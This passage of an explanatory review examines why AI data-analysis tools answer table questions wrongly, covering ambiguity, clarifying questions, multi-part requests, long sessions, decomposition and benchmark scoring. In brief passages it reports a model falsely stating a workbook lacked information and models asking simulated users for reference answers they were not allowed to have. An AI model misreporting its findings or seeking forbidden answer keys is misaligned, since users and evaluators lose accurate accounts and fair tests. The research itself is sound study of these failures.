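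Asking the user is probably not the right remedy here. Someone who wants the name of a school does not want a summary row, and probably does not know that the table has any. The model needed to inspect the data instead. Hu and colleagues count such cases together with those where the user's meaning was really unclear, so we cannot tell from their figures how many of the failures a user could have prevented.

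Two features of the experiment also limit how far its results apply to real conversations. First, as in the earlier comparison of SQL and pandas, the answers came from the reference program, not from a user. Second, a model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, assigned the causes of failure. Human annotators agreed with it on 84% of a sample of 120 failures and attributed 57% of the sample to unasked decisions, compared with the model's 60%. The order of the causes is therefore more reliable than their exact shares.

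Another source of error is that each reference program follows only one reading of the question, so a model that chooses a different valid reading can be marked wrong. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, identified 79 BIRD questions with two valid readings. Accepting either reading raised the accuracy of four models on these questions from 25% to 57%. Some of the decisions that models "missed" in the pandas experiment may also reflect the habits of the people who wrote the benchmark.

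The list of five kinds of decision seems to help beyond the benefit of asking questions at all. Hu and colleagues compared it with a prompt that let three models ask any question. Asking without the list raised accuracy by 3 to 10 points, and the list added another 10 to 18. However, they drew up the list from errors that models made on the same test questions, so it may help less with other data.

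### Harder conversations

*BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on database tasks with an average of about four ambiguities each. Twelve annotators took clear tasks and made the wording vague or removed a definition from the background notes. In one task, the user asks about "urgent care", which depends on a score that the notes no longer explain. If the model completes the task, the user makes a follow-up request. Some tasks require the model to change the database, not just read it.

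The model can use a limited number of turns for clarifying questions: one for each planned ambiguity, plus three to represent the user's patience. In a second version of the test, the model decides when to ask, search the notes or try a query, and each action uses part of a budget.

GPT-5 completed both requests in only 8.7% of the 600 tasks in the fixed conversation and 17.0% when it could choose its own actions. The best model in the fixed conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed both in 16.3%. Much better models have appeared since then, and the scores were low partly because the SQL was difficult. To test how much the questions mattered, Huo and colleagues gave GPT-5 the clarifying conversations of two models that had done better, Qwen-3-Coder and o3-mini. GPT-5 then completed more tasks, so its own questions had lowered its score.

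Huo and colleagues also found that simulated users can be too helpful. When a model asked for information it was not allowed to have, such as the reference answer, ordinary simulated users responded improperly in up to 67% of cases. They built a simulated user that sorts each question into one of three permitted kinds before replying, which cut the failure rate to as low as 2.7%. On 100 tasks, seven models' success rates with the new simulated user also correlated more closely with their success rates with human experts (0.84, up from 0.61).

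People do not always answer a clarifying question fully. For example, a user who is asked for a date column and an amount may reply only "the amount paid". The simulated user in ABISS never gives vague or mistaken replies. *AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) describes CLARITY (Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) as a benchmark that tests how text-to-SQL systems handle partial replies.

Models seldom recover from a poor first clarifying question. In ABISS, the model went on to get a relevant reply in only 7% of conversations where its first question was about a side issue, and in 17% of those where it was irrelevant.

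### Choosing a good question

A clarifying question may not help if it is too vague. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives an example from a financial table with columns for 2018 and 2019. A user wanted the operating loss carryforward, a tax item. One model asked for more context, the user simply repeated the request, and the model gave the wrong figure, 131,028. Another model asked which period the user meant, was told the end of 2019, and gave the correct figure, 73,260.

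*AmbiSQL* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem with multiple-choice questions. The system, built at Alibaba, first has a language model mark the ambiguous phrases in a request and assign each to one of seven types. It then offers the user possible meanings for each phrase, with details from the database. If a request mentions schools in Fresno, for example, the user might choose between the city and the county. Each multiple-choice question also has an "Abstain" option for users who consider it irrelevant and an "Others" option for typing a different answer. The system rewrites the request to include the replies and checks the new version for further ambiguity before writing any SQL.

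Ding and colleagues demonstrate AmbiSQL on 40 ambiguous questions but do not report how much it improves accuracy. The method also relies on the model to spot the ambiguous phrases, which was the main weakness of the models in ABISS.

If a request is unclear in several ways, a tool has to decide what to ask about first. *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that picks the question whose answer should remove the most uncertainty. A language model writes several candidate queries and gives each a probability. The system then compares the queries piece by piece, and each difference becomes a possible question.

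Take "What were February sales?" on the orders table, and suppose that the model produces four candidates with these probabilities:

| Date used | Amount used | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order date | Paid | 500 | 0.5 |
| Order date | List price | 1,100 | 0.3 |
| Ship date | Paid | 650 | 0.1 |
| Ship date | List price | 750 | 0.1 |

Entropy measures how uncertain the system is about which candidate is right. It is zero when one candidate is certain, and grows as the probability spreads over more of them:

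$$
H(Y) = -\sum_{y} P(y)\log_2 P(y)
$$

Here *Y* stands for the intended query. The four probabilities give an entropy of 1.69 bits. The expected information gain of asking about a decision *X* is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the user has answered:

$$
I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)
$$

Suppose the system asks about the date first. The user will say "order date" with a probability of 0.8, which leaves two candidates in a ratio of 5 to 3 and an entropy of 0.95 bits. The user will say "ship date" with a probability of 0.2, which leaves two equally likely candidates and an entropy of 1 bit. On average, the question reduces the entropy from 1.69 to 0.96 bits, a gain of about 0.72 bits when calculated from the unrounded figures. Asking about the amount leaves an average of 0.71 bits and gains 0.97, so the system should ask about the amount first.

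If the user replies "the amount paid", the system drops both list-price candidates and rescales the remaining probabilities to 0.83 for the order date and 0.17 for the ship date. It then repeats the process until one candidate is probable enough or there is nothing left to ask.

Qiu and colleagues tested this on 290 Spider questions for which every candidate had a probability below 0.7. Execution accuracy was 76.6%, compared with 70.1% when the system chose at random what to ask the user. Choosing well evidently helps, but even random questions about real differences between the candidates work fairly well.

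The method can only ask about differences among its candidates. If a model strongly favours the order date, all the candidates may use it, and the system will then never ask about the date. A method that Li and colleagues describe has the same limitation. It writes a second query independently and resumes asking questions if the two disagree, but both queries can make the same wrong assumption.

Qiu and colleagues' calculation also doesn't account for whether a difference in the code changes the result. AskWise checks this by running the queries, and it asks about a choice only if it finds two interpretations that differ in that choice alone and give different answers. On 120 simulated sales tasks, a system that asked about every choice asked four questions per task, and 79% of them made no difference. AskWise averaged fewer than one question per task and always reached the right answer.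 These tasks were easier than real ones, though, because the correct interpretation was always among the 16 that AskWise considered.

Liang and colleagues also warn against relying on a match between two results if the data may contain errors. For February sales by order date, the amount paid is 500 with or without order 6, because its customer has paid nothing. If that zero is a typing error and the customer has paid 500, including the order raises the total to 1,000. Swapping two values in one column made matching results differ in 424 of the 1,206 pairs of competing queries that Liang and colleagues examined. AskWise can therefore ask about a doubtful record as well as about what the user meant.

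Query results can also make a clarifying question easier to answer. *Probing Ambiguity* (2026) describes a system that runs the competing queries before writing each clarifying question, so that it can point out how their results differ. A user who isn't sure what "list price" means in this table may recognise 500 as the usual February figure.

### When is a question worth the interruption?

Some of a model's clarifying questions will be unnecessary, and many people dislike a tool that keeps asking. In ABISS, when the models received no label for a question, the four largest open models asked for clarification on about 4% to 7% of the clear questions, and the five smaller ones on about 22% to 27%. This did not measurably reduce accuracy, but it would have wasted the user's time.

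A simple rule is to ask when the chance of a wrong reading, multiplied by the cost of that mistake, exceeds the cost of asking:

$$
p \times L > c
$$

Here *p* is the chance that the tool's best guess is wrong, *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *c* is the loss from interrupting the user. Suppose a clarifying question about February sales takes the user one minute, and the tool's best guess has a 0.5 probability of being right, so *p* is also 0.5. If the user just wants a rough idea and a wrong figure would waste five minutes, the expected loss from guessing is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 minutes. That is more than the one minute the question takes, so the tool should ask.

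Now suppose the company has a written definition of sales, which reduces the chance of a wrong reading to 2%. The expected loss falls to 0.1 minutes, so the tool should answer directly. But if the figure is going into a report to the board and a mistake would take four hours to fix, the expected loss is 0.02 × 240 = 4.8 minutes, so it's worth taking a minute to confirm the definition.

A tool choosing between several questions should count only the errors that each one would prevent. Asking about the amount reduces the chance of a wrong reading from 50% to 20%, on average. For the user who wants a rough idea, this saves 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 minutes, which is more than the question takes. Asking about the date would reduce the chance only to 40% and save half a minute, so it isn't worth asking first.

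If the user chooses the amount paid, there is still a one-in-six chance that they meant the ship date. A second question would save 0.83 minutes on average, slightly less than the time it takes, so the tool should answer 500 and mention that it went by order date. For the board report, the same question would save 40 minutes on average, so the tool should ask it.

*L* and *c* depend on the situation. *CLARA* (2026), a study of questions about cancer genetics data, compared two systems for deciding when to ask. One missed one question that needed clarification. The other missed none but interrupted the user unnecessarily 13 times. If missing an ambiguous question does more harm than 13 unnecessary interruptions, the more cautious system is better, even though it was less accurate overall at deciding when to ask. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers one person supervising several tasks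 at once. Interrupting that person is more disruptive because it takes attention from the other tasks, but a tool that can do other work while it waits loses less time.

The hardest number to estimate is *p*. A model that misses the second reading will estimate it as close to zero, and comparing its answer with other models' answers may not help, since they tend to default to the same reading. A record of how often users correct a particular reading would give a better estimate. Without one, it's safer to confirm the reading with the user whenever a mistake would be serious, however confident the model is.

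A tool can also reduce *c* by answering the question under every reading instead of asking the user for clarification. Commercial tools don't do this by default, according to Xu and colleagues. Snowflake's Cortex Analyst rejects questions that it classifies as ambiguous, and Databricks' Genie asks for clarification when instructed to. When these tools do answer, they use one reading and state it.

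Xu and colleagues tested how often models report both readings of an ambiguous calculation. In one example, a user wants the average rental price per day for two films. Each rental costs $6, but one lasts two days and the other six. Averaging the daily prices gives $2.00, while dividing the average price by the average number of days gives $1.50. The researchers prompted the models to state their assumptions and provide SQL for other interpretations, but the four models, including the recent GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, returned both answers in only 15% to 58% of the tests in which they could calculate both.

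Xu and colleagues got better results by having the model first decide whether a request had more than one reading, and then answer each reading in a separate call. Compared with giving a single answer, this increased the share of ambiguous requests for which the model answered every reading by 29 to 63 percentage points. In simulated conversations, it also took 35 to 41 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking a clarifying question.

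## Why do long and multi-part requests go wrong?

A request can be clear in every detail and still get a wrong answer because it asks for several things at once. Suppose a user of the orders table writes:

> For each region, give the total paid, the number of orders and the largest customer by amount paid. Also list any orders that have not shipped.

The correct answer has four parts. Three of them fit in a table:

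| Region | Total paid | Number of orders | Largest customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 340 | 3 | Ames (290) |
| South | 450 | 3 | Boro (300) |

The fourth is that order 6 has not shipped.

Each part takes only a line or two of pandas. The user could check the answer by eye with six rows, but in a file with thousands of rows, the following kinds of mistakes would be easy to miss.

### Four kinds of mistake

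The model may answer only part of the request, returning the table above without mentioning order 6. Everything in the answer is correct, so the user will notice the omission only by comparing the answer with the request.

The model may also fail to apply a condition that the user never stated. Suppose the spreadsheet ends with a row that has "Total" in the region column and 790 under `paid`. The user knows this row isn't an order and wouldn't think to say so. A program that treats it as an order reports a third region called "Total". If the user asks for the North's share of all payments, the program divides 340 by 1,580 and returns 22% instead of the correct 43%.

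A program can also read the wrong table or record. If the workbook keeps the 2025 orders on another sheet with the same column names, the same code runs on either sheet without an error.

Finally, an early mistake can carry through to later parts. Many analyses start by removing incomplete rows, which takes one line in pandas:

```python
df = df.dropna()
```

This deletes every row with a blank cell, including order 6. The number of orders in the South falls from three to two, and the list of unshipped orders comes back empty. The totals and the largest customers stay the same because the customer paid nothing for order 6. One bad line makes two parts of the answer wrong, and the two correct parts make the whole answer look sound.

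### How errors add up

Suppose a tool gets each part of a request right with probability *p*, and a mistake in one part has no effect on the others. The probability that all *n* parts are right is then:

$$
P(\text{all right}) = p^{\,n}
$$

For four parts at 90% each, this is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. For ten parts it is 35%.

Mistakes in different parts of an answer are often connected, as the `dropna()` example shows. If each of four parts is right 90% of the time, the whole answer would be right 90% of the time when errors always affect all four parts together, but only 60% of the time when no answer has more than one error.

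Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues (2026), in *Data Analysis in the Wild*, measured how well models handled both the separate parts of a request and the whole request. Their benchmark, DataGovBench, has 211 questions about CSV files from government open-data sites. The files average about 210,000 rows each. More than half of the questions (116) have several parts, and for these the model also received the earlier conversation. The models wrote Python code and had up to three attempts to fix a crash. A further step checked the output for obvious faults.

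| Model | Individual parts correct | Whole questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.4% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.2% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 48.9% | 34.8% |
| GPT-4o | 39.1% | 27.0% |

Gemini answered 50% of individual parts correctly. If its mistakes were independent of each other, it would have answered roughly 31% of whole questions correctly. It actually answered 39% correctly, which suggests that its mistakes tend to fall in the same questions, although some of the difference may be because the single-part questions were easier.

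### Incomplete answers

Early models often answered one part of a question and left out the rest. *DataAgent* (Mishra, Braham and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 on 15 tables of 50 to 300 rows, with 15 questions about each. The system wrote a plan in plain language, then turned it into Python code, mostly using pandas. It answered 74 of the 225 questions correctly, or 33%.

When a question required several outputs, GPT-3.5 most commonly got one right and left the others incomplete. When Mishra and colleagues split these questions into separate ones, the model generally answered them correctly. This suggests that it could do the individual calculations but failed to do all of them in response to one request. Mishra and colleagues don't report how many such cases there were, so the size of the effect is unknown.

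Much newer models still give incomplete answers. In *GDP.xlsx*, Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026) tested 20 model configurations on 70 requests that professionals in 13 fields wrote about 58 Excel workbooks and 12 CSV files. The requests are short, with a median of about 56 words, and 58 of the 70 don't contain the word "tab" or "sheet". Each model worked in an environment with Python and spreadsheet software and had up to an hour per attempt.

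Each of the 70 tasks has a list of criteria that define a correct answer, with 791 criteria in total. Some test whether the answer contains every item requested (completeness), and others test whether it contains only those items (exclusivity). In 39 tasks, the answer has to pass both kinds of test. A model judge, which is a language model that grades another model's answers, checks each criterion and can open the file to do so.

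One request asks which fields in a set of medical forms identify patients who have not left home for over four weeks, or who have arthritis. The user wants the codes and their values. The seven criteria require, among other things:

- all eight codes for housebound patients, and no others
- both arthritis fields, and no others
- the correct values
- a statement that one of the forms, the baseline form, has no arthritis field.

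GPT 6 Astra found only three of the eight housebound codes. Those three were correct and had the right values, but the attempt failed because Garre and colleagues pass an attempt only if it meets every criterion.

The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of its attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 30.3% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 29.1%, while the median for all 20 configurations was 19.3%. With only 70 tasks, the top score has a standard error of up to 5.8 points, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

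These scores don't show how often such models fail in ordinary use. The professionals built each task around a workflow in which AI models had already failed them, so the benchmark leaves out work that models do well. The all-or-nothing rule also gives low scores to models whose answers are mostly right. Tasks have about 11 criteria on average, and a model that met each of 11 independent criteria 92% of the time would pass only 40% of its attempts. Still, the strict rule suits this kind of work, because someone who needs all eight codes can't use a list of only three.

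Garre and colleagues analyse three other failures. In one, the user wanted a table of tenancies with a discount about to end or a break clause that allowed an early exit from the lease. Muse Spark 1.3 listed the six with discounts ending but left out the three with break clauses, which were on a different sheet. A filter on that sheet hid one of the three.

In another, the user asked for the location and number of an electrical cabinet. Gemini 3.8 Flash picked a plausible cabinet from a list, but the label of the right one appeared only in a diagram pasted onto a worksheet. In the last case, GPT 6 Astra recommended two products that looked equally ready on the main status sheet. Another sheet, which listed who was handling each product's certification, showed that only one was cleared. The model's response also included the false claim that the workbook didn't contain this information.

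The medical and tenancy answers left out items, while the other two relied on the wrong record. The examples show that a correct but incomplete answer can come from a search that stopped too early, but we can't judge from four chosen examples how common each problem is.

The cabinet case also points to a limit of dataframe tools. Loading a workbook into dataframes keeps the cell values but discards comments, colours and pasted images. In 21 of the 70 tasks, the answer depends on layout or on such features. For most of these tasks, a tool that passes only dataframes to its model leaves out information needed for the answer.

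### Which mistakes are most common?

Two studies sorted larger numbers of wrong answers by cause. Hasegawa and colleagues examined the errors of Gemini 2.5 Flash on the government CSV files:

| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Did not apply an unstated condition | 32.4% |
| Prepared the data wrongly, for example by misreading dates | 23.2% |
| Used a wrong result from an earlier part | 8.7% |
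| Drew a chart wrongly | 6.8% |
| Chose the wrong table | 4.3% |
| Misapplied a data dictionary or similar document | 3.9% |
| Other | 20.7% |

In a typical case of an unstated condition, a population table had separate rows for men, women and the total, so a program that added up all the rows would count everyone twice. The summary rows in the Contra Costa schools example caused a similar mistake.

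Giving the model a better description of the data seems to help with such cases. When Hasegawa and colleagues replaced the first ten rows in the prompt with a summary of each column, Gemini's accuracy on whole questions rose from 31.0% to 36.0%. For a column of categories, the summary listed up to 20 different values, so the model would usually see a value like "Total". Adding more raw rows to the prompt, up to 200, lowered accuracy to 27.5%.

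The 8.7% figure for errors carried forward probably understates how common they are in long requests, since they can't occur in a question with only one part. In most of these cases, the code for the current part was correct and only its starting point was wrong.

The Data Agent Benchmark, from Ma, Shankar and colleagues' *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026), has 104 questions, each of which requires data from at least two databases. The best system, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex software, answered 57% correctly. Among wrong answers from the three systems in the test, 57% came from faulty code, 31% from a wrong plan and 11% from choosing the wrong data.

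A wrong plan leads to a wrong answer even if the code carries it out correctly. One model, for example, had to find the average rating of books by decade. It averaged each book's ratings and then averaged those averages, which gives a book with two reviews as much weight as one with a thousand. On the orders table, the same plan would average the customers' averages in the North (145 for Ames and 50 for Cole) and get 97.50, but the average payment per order there is 340 ÷ 3, or about 113.

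Faulty code included a search for "MALE" that also matched "FEMALE". Models also chose the wrong data. One searched the description column for a book's language, which was in the details column.

The share of coding errors depends partly on how Ma and colleagues built the benchmark. To imitate messy company data, they gave the same book different identifiers in two databases and moved dates and amounts from their own columns into sentences. Answering questions about a tidy spreadsheet would take less of the kind of code that failed here.

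The exact shares are also uncertain, because GPT-5 assigned the causes, and a human reviewer fully agreed with it on only 20 of 30 cases. GPT-5.4 judged the same answers and attributed 44% of them to faulty code and 42% to a wrong plan. Both judges attributed far fewer to the wrong data, at 11% and 13%. The benchmark's scoring accepts an answer that contains the correct result even if it also contains something false, so these figures leave out such errors.

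Both studies suggest that choosing the wrong table is a fairly uncommon cause of error, and that models more often find the right data but use it incorrectly. Their error categories don't match exactly, though. Failing to exclude a total row would count as an "unstated condition" error in one study and probably as a "wrong plan" in the other.

It is also unclear how well database results carry over to messy files. In the BIRD-Python tests, most models did better in SQL than in Python's pandas library. Hasegawa and colleagues found the opposite on their government files, where Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 54.5% of the text questions correctly in Python and 24.1% in SQL. The SQL queries had more syntax errors and more often used the wrong columns. The reference answers came from Python code, which may also have favoured Python.

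### Long sessions

People often spread an analysis over many messages, and each new message may depend on earlier ones. Suppose a user defines sales as the amount paid and gets 450 for the South. The user then asks for the figure at list price, which is 1,050. Several messages later, the user asks for the South's sales "as before". If the program still uses list price, it returns 1,050 instead of 450.

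*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of session in Python notebooks, where results stay in memory from one request to the next. It has 68 sessions built from published analyses on Kaggle, a data science website, with 2,225 requests in all, or about 33 per session. Some requests change a definition, some make a temporary "what if" assumption, and others return to an earlier version. On average, a request depends on something from about 11 turns before.

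Of the five models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro got the most requests right (48.5%) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro the fewest (32.0%). All five date from the first half of 2026 or earlier. Accuracy was nearly 47 percentage points lower in the last tenth of a session than in the first. Some of that drop must come from harder questions, because later requests combine more results from earlier ones.

Xu and colleagues attribute 52% to 69% of errors, depending on the model, to the length of the session. In the largest group of these errors, the model carried out the latest step correctly but started from an earlier result that was wrong. Models also often used the wrong version of a definition or table. They less often forgot something the user had said.

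The models also took about four fewer steps per request near the end of a session than at the start. They relied more on tables they had already built and did less checking, which may have left early mistakes uncorrected.

As a possible remedy, Xu and colleagues cleared the program's memory once per session and rebuilt the tables from the conversation. Accuracy rose slightly in sessions that had been going badly but fell substantially in those that had been going well. They conclude that a reset removes bad results from the weaker sessions and useful results from the stronger ones.

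However, the evidence for this is weak. The researchers sorted the sessions by their scores without a reset, then compared scores with and without a reset on the same requests. Model answers vary from one run to the next, so sessions with unusually low scores would tend to improve on a second run, and those with unusually high scores would tend to get worse, even if the reset had no effect.

A tool also has to pass the earlier conversation to the model, or the model can't interpret a request like "as before". *Memory Architectures for Multi-Turn Text-to-SQL* (2026) tested five models on databases. They answered 15% to 19% of requests correctly when given each message alone, and 75% to 86% when also given the recent conversation.

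### Does splitting a request help?

Splitting a question with several parts into several complete questions improved the answers in DataAgent. But answers get worse when a user asks one question and supplies its conditions over several messages.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues measured the second case in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). They broke complete requests, including text-to-SQL questions from the Spider benchmark, into small pieces of information. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. On the orders table, such a user might write "How much did customers pay?", then "I only need February", then "Go by order date", then "Split it by region".

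On the database questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% with the original request and 95% when the request was split into pieces and given all at once as a list. When the pieces came one at a time, its score fell to 44%, and none of the 15 models scored above 52%. The list contained the same information, so the drop came from giving the pieces one at a time.

Laban and colleagues found that the models tended to give a full answer too early, guess the missing details, and then build on that answer when the real details arrived. Repeating the whole request at the end raised GPT-4o's average score across four kinds of task from 59% to 77%, still below the 93% it scored when it received the complete request at the start. A user who has corrected a tool several times may therefore do better to start a new conversation with one complete request.

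These models are old, and the problem may be largely fixable. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that additional training closed most of the gap for five models. The training teaches a model to wait for missing details, then give the same final answer it would have given if the request had been complete from the start.

Many tools split complex questions automatically. One model call divides the question into smaller ones, other calls write a query for each, and a final call combines them. *Rethinking Decomposition* (Liao, Gill and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with writing a single query directly. The main test had 100 questions about a database of US bridges, and all versions of the system got the same description of the data and the same chances to repair errors.

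Splitting questions did not improve accuracy. GPT-4o answered 90% correctly without splitting, 85% when a model decided which questions to split, and 86% when that model was told to split almost all of them. With GPT-4.1 mini, splitting almost every question corrected five wrong answers but made six correct ones wrong. It also raised the average time per question from 6 to 20 seconds. The test was too small to rule out a gain or loss of several percentage points, and the models were not recent.

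Human reviewers judged 97% of the smaller questions valid, but some errors arose when the system combined the results. For example, one question asked for the 15 states with the most bridges, along with each state's national rank by average bridge age and by deck area. The system selected the 15 states first and then ranked them only against one another.

The same thing can happen with the orders table. Suppose the user wants the two customers who paid the most, with each one's rank among all customers by list price. The two are Boro and Ames, who rank second and third because Dunn has the highest list price. If a program selects Boro and Ames first and then ranks them, Boro comes out first and Ames second. Each step looks reasonable alone, but the program should have ranked all the customers before selecting two.

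Splitting may still help with a minority of difficult questions. *DecoSearch* (2026) describes a text-to-SQL system that first judges whether a question needs splitting, and answers about four out of five directly. On 770 BIRD questions, removing the splitting step lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. Splitting every question did much more harm, lowering accuracy by 10.7 points.

Both experiments used SQL and mostly concerned single questions that needed several connected steps. In the four-part request about regions, by contrast, each part can start from the full orders table and nobody has to combine the results into one query, so it is a good candidate for separate questions. If one program then deletes the rows with blank cells, the deletion affects only its own part of the answer. A request for customer rankings should not be split, because the correct rank depends on customers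 who don't appear in the final answer.

Asking separate questions also makes it harder for the model to skip a part, since each question needs its own reply. Separate questions don't help when the user leaves out a condition. For example, if the user doesn't say to exclude the spreadsheet's "Total" row, each new program can again count that row as an order.

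## Why do answers include things nobody asked for?

Suppose someone asks a tool which orders have not shipped. The correct answer is order 6, but the tool returns orders 5 and 6. Nothing is missing, yet half of the answer is wrong, because order 5 shipped on 1 March. A program like this one would produce it:

```python
df[~(df["ship_date"] <= "2026-02-28")]
```

The sign `~` means "not", so the program keeps every order except those that shipped by the end of February. That suits someone closing the February accounts, but it misleads someone in March who wants to know which orders still have to ship.

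Researchers describe such answers with two measures. Recall is the share of the requested items that the answer contains, and precision is the share of the answer's items that the user requested. If *R* is the set of requested items and *A* is the set of items in the answer, then:

$$
\text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap R|}{|R|} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap R|}{|A|}
$$

Here recall is 1 of 1, or 100%, and precision is 1 of 2, or 50%. GDP.xlsx calls an answer complete if its recall is 100% and exclusive if its precision is 100%. Some benchmarks combine recall and precision into F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. For orders 5 and 6, F1 is 67%.

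### Rows, columns, calculations and commentary

An extra row causes the most harm because it is included in any later calculation. The list price of the unshipped orders is 500, but the two returned rows add up to 550. An extra column doesn't change the totals, so if the tool returns order 6 with its customer and list price, the user can ignore the additions.

A tool may also add a chart or a calculation, such as unshipped orders' share of the total list price (36%). That figure is correct, but it gives the user one more number to check. Commentary from outside the data is worse, because the user can't check it against the table. For example, the tool might add that Dunn's order is probably waiting for stock.

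Akhtar, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *TANQ*, counted unrequested columns in an early test. They asked models to build tables from Wikipedia material. The questions named every column they wanted, such as the composer and release year of each film, so an extra column was easy to recognise. The researchers then read a sample of the answers and recorded the share with each fault:

| Model | Unrequested column | Missing column | Missing row |
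|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 5.9% | 37.3% | 80.4% |
| PaLM-2 | 9.8% | 33.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.9% | 0% | 27.5% |
| PaLM-2 with search tools | 2.0% | 3.9% | 78.4% |

The percentages suggest about 50 answers per model, so each figure in the first column represents only one to five answers. Omissions were far more common than additions. The overall scores also suggest this, with the best model, Gemini Flash, having a precision of 67% and a recall of 59%. However, wrong cell values also lower precision, so it doesn't measure additions alone. These models are old, and they wrote their tables directly instead of running code on a dataframe.

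### Helper columns

A program often has to calculate something that the user didn't ask to see. To find out which customer paid the most, it needs each customer's total:

```python
df.groupby("customer")["paid"].sum().nlargest(1)
```

This returns Boro and the number 300. With `idxmax()` instead of `nlargest(1)`, it returns only the name. Helper values can therefore end up in an answer, but it is unknown how many of the extra columns in practice come from this.

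People who write reference queries face the same choice. *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* (2025) points out that a question doesn't always make clear which columns to return, and gives the example of a reference query that returns a state but leaves out its number of students. In *Same Data, Different Schemas* (2026), another text-to-SQL study, the models' choice of columns varied so widely that the researchers told them to return only the identifiers of matching records. Otherwise, this variation would have obscured the effect of database design on accuracy, which the researchers wanted to measure.

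### Returning both readings

A model may also return two results because the question has two readings. GPT-3.5 often did this when one word fitted several columns, and such an answer would satisfy both simulated users in ABISS. The cause of this well-documented behaviour is unclear. GPT-3.5 might have detected the ambiguity or just matched the word to every column name that resembled it.

Some evidence from ordinary text suggests that uncertainty makes answers longer. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work in which wordy answers were often less accurate and tended to coincide with statistical signs of uncertainty in the model. This is a correlation, and hard questions could cause both the wordiness and the uncertainty.

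Borisov and colleagues gave 76 models 304 prompts that needed only a very short answer. They counted how many characters each response had beyond a minimal answer written in advance. Sixty prompts were vague or meaningless, like "fix this", and called for little more than a brief request for details, but models often responded with content nobody had requested. Another 118 prompts asked for one line of code, including simple SQL, and the excess there was mostly explanation and formatting. The typical excess differed about tenfold between models, so a large excess is not inevitable.

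### Does training reward fuller answers?

Many chatbots are trained partly on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to choose longer answers, the chatbot may learn to write more than necessary.

There is strong evidence that preference training rewarded older chat models for longer answers. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) recounts a 2024 experiment in which researchers replaced the reward model with a rule based only on length, which reproduced most of the improvement that preference training normally brings. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects findings that people choose longer answers slightly more often, and that training greatly amplifies this preference. Two methods of correcting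 for it made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

Not all newer reward models favour long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem they prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a correct answer padded to nearly 500 words. An older model did no better than chance at ordinary lengths, but usually chose the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer ones were instead more likely to prefer the wrong answer when the correct one was long. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length, and had apparently overcorrected.

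Preference training may lead models to add columns, charts or remarks to answers about tables, but this is a conjecture. The experiments used chat and mathematics, where length is measured in words. Their results may not apply to tables, because a query can return ten extra columns with very little extra text. A direct test would give a model the same table questions before and after preference training and count the unrequested items.

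### Rules against surplus

Competitors in SemEval-2025 Task 8, the dataframe competition, had a practical reason to keep extra material out of their answers, since each question had a short answer of a fixed type. Site, Erdemir and Eryiğit (2025), in *ITUNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 8*, reproduce the rules they gave their models. The program a model wrote had to print its result on one line, without explanations, intermediate steps or tables. The result could only be true or false, a single value, a number, or a list. For the unshipped orders, the program would have to print `[6]`.

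The team's best model correctly answered 84.7% of the test questions on the full tables. Site and colleagues don't report a run without these rules, so the rules' effect on accuracy is unknown. The I2R team's experiment with predicted answer types suggests that a fixed format helps.

The rules don't prevent extra items within a list, so `[5, 6]` would also be allowed. But they don't allow warnings, so a program that follows them has to print a value when asked which region made the most profit, even if the table contains no costs.

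### The same answer can pass and fail

Benchmarks disagree about whether extra information in an answer is an error. BIRD's main score, execution accuracy, requires the result of the model's query to match the reference result exactly, so a correct answer with one additional column fails. But BIRD's site, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, says the benchmark allows extra rows when several records tie for first place, accepting queries that return all of them as well as queries that return one.

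xlang-ai's *Spider 2.0*, a newer and harder benchmark than the original Spider, is more lenient about columns. For each question its makers choose the essential columns, and the scoring program checks only whether these appear in the result. For a report on how seven technology stocks have performed this year, for example, it looks for the stock symbol and the change in price, and ignores everything else. *Spider 2.0-AIFunc*, an extension with SQL that calls AI functions, keeps this system. One of its questions requires just the first column, while another requires seven columns and skips the fourth.

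A third approach gives partial credit. Eizaguirre, Tissen and Sánchez-Artigas (2026), in *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at Text-to-"Big SQL"?*, study databases so large that running a query again is expensive. They treat missing columns and a wrong number of rows as failures, because the user needs a new query. An extra column only lowers the score, since an experienced user can delete it with one command. They multiply the score by column precision, the share of returned columns that appear in the reference result, and then adjust it for speed.

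The table below applies the three approaches to the question about unshipped orders, assuming that the reference result contains only the order number:

| Answer | BIRD | Spider 2.0 | Eizaguirre and colleagues, before adjusting for speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 6 | Pass | Pass | 1 |
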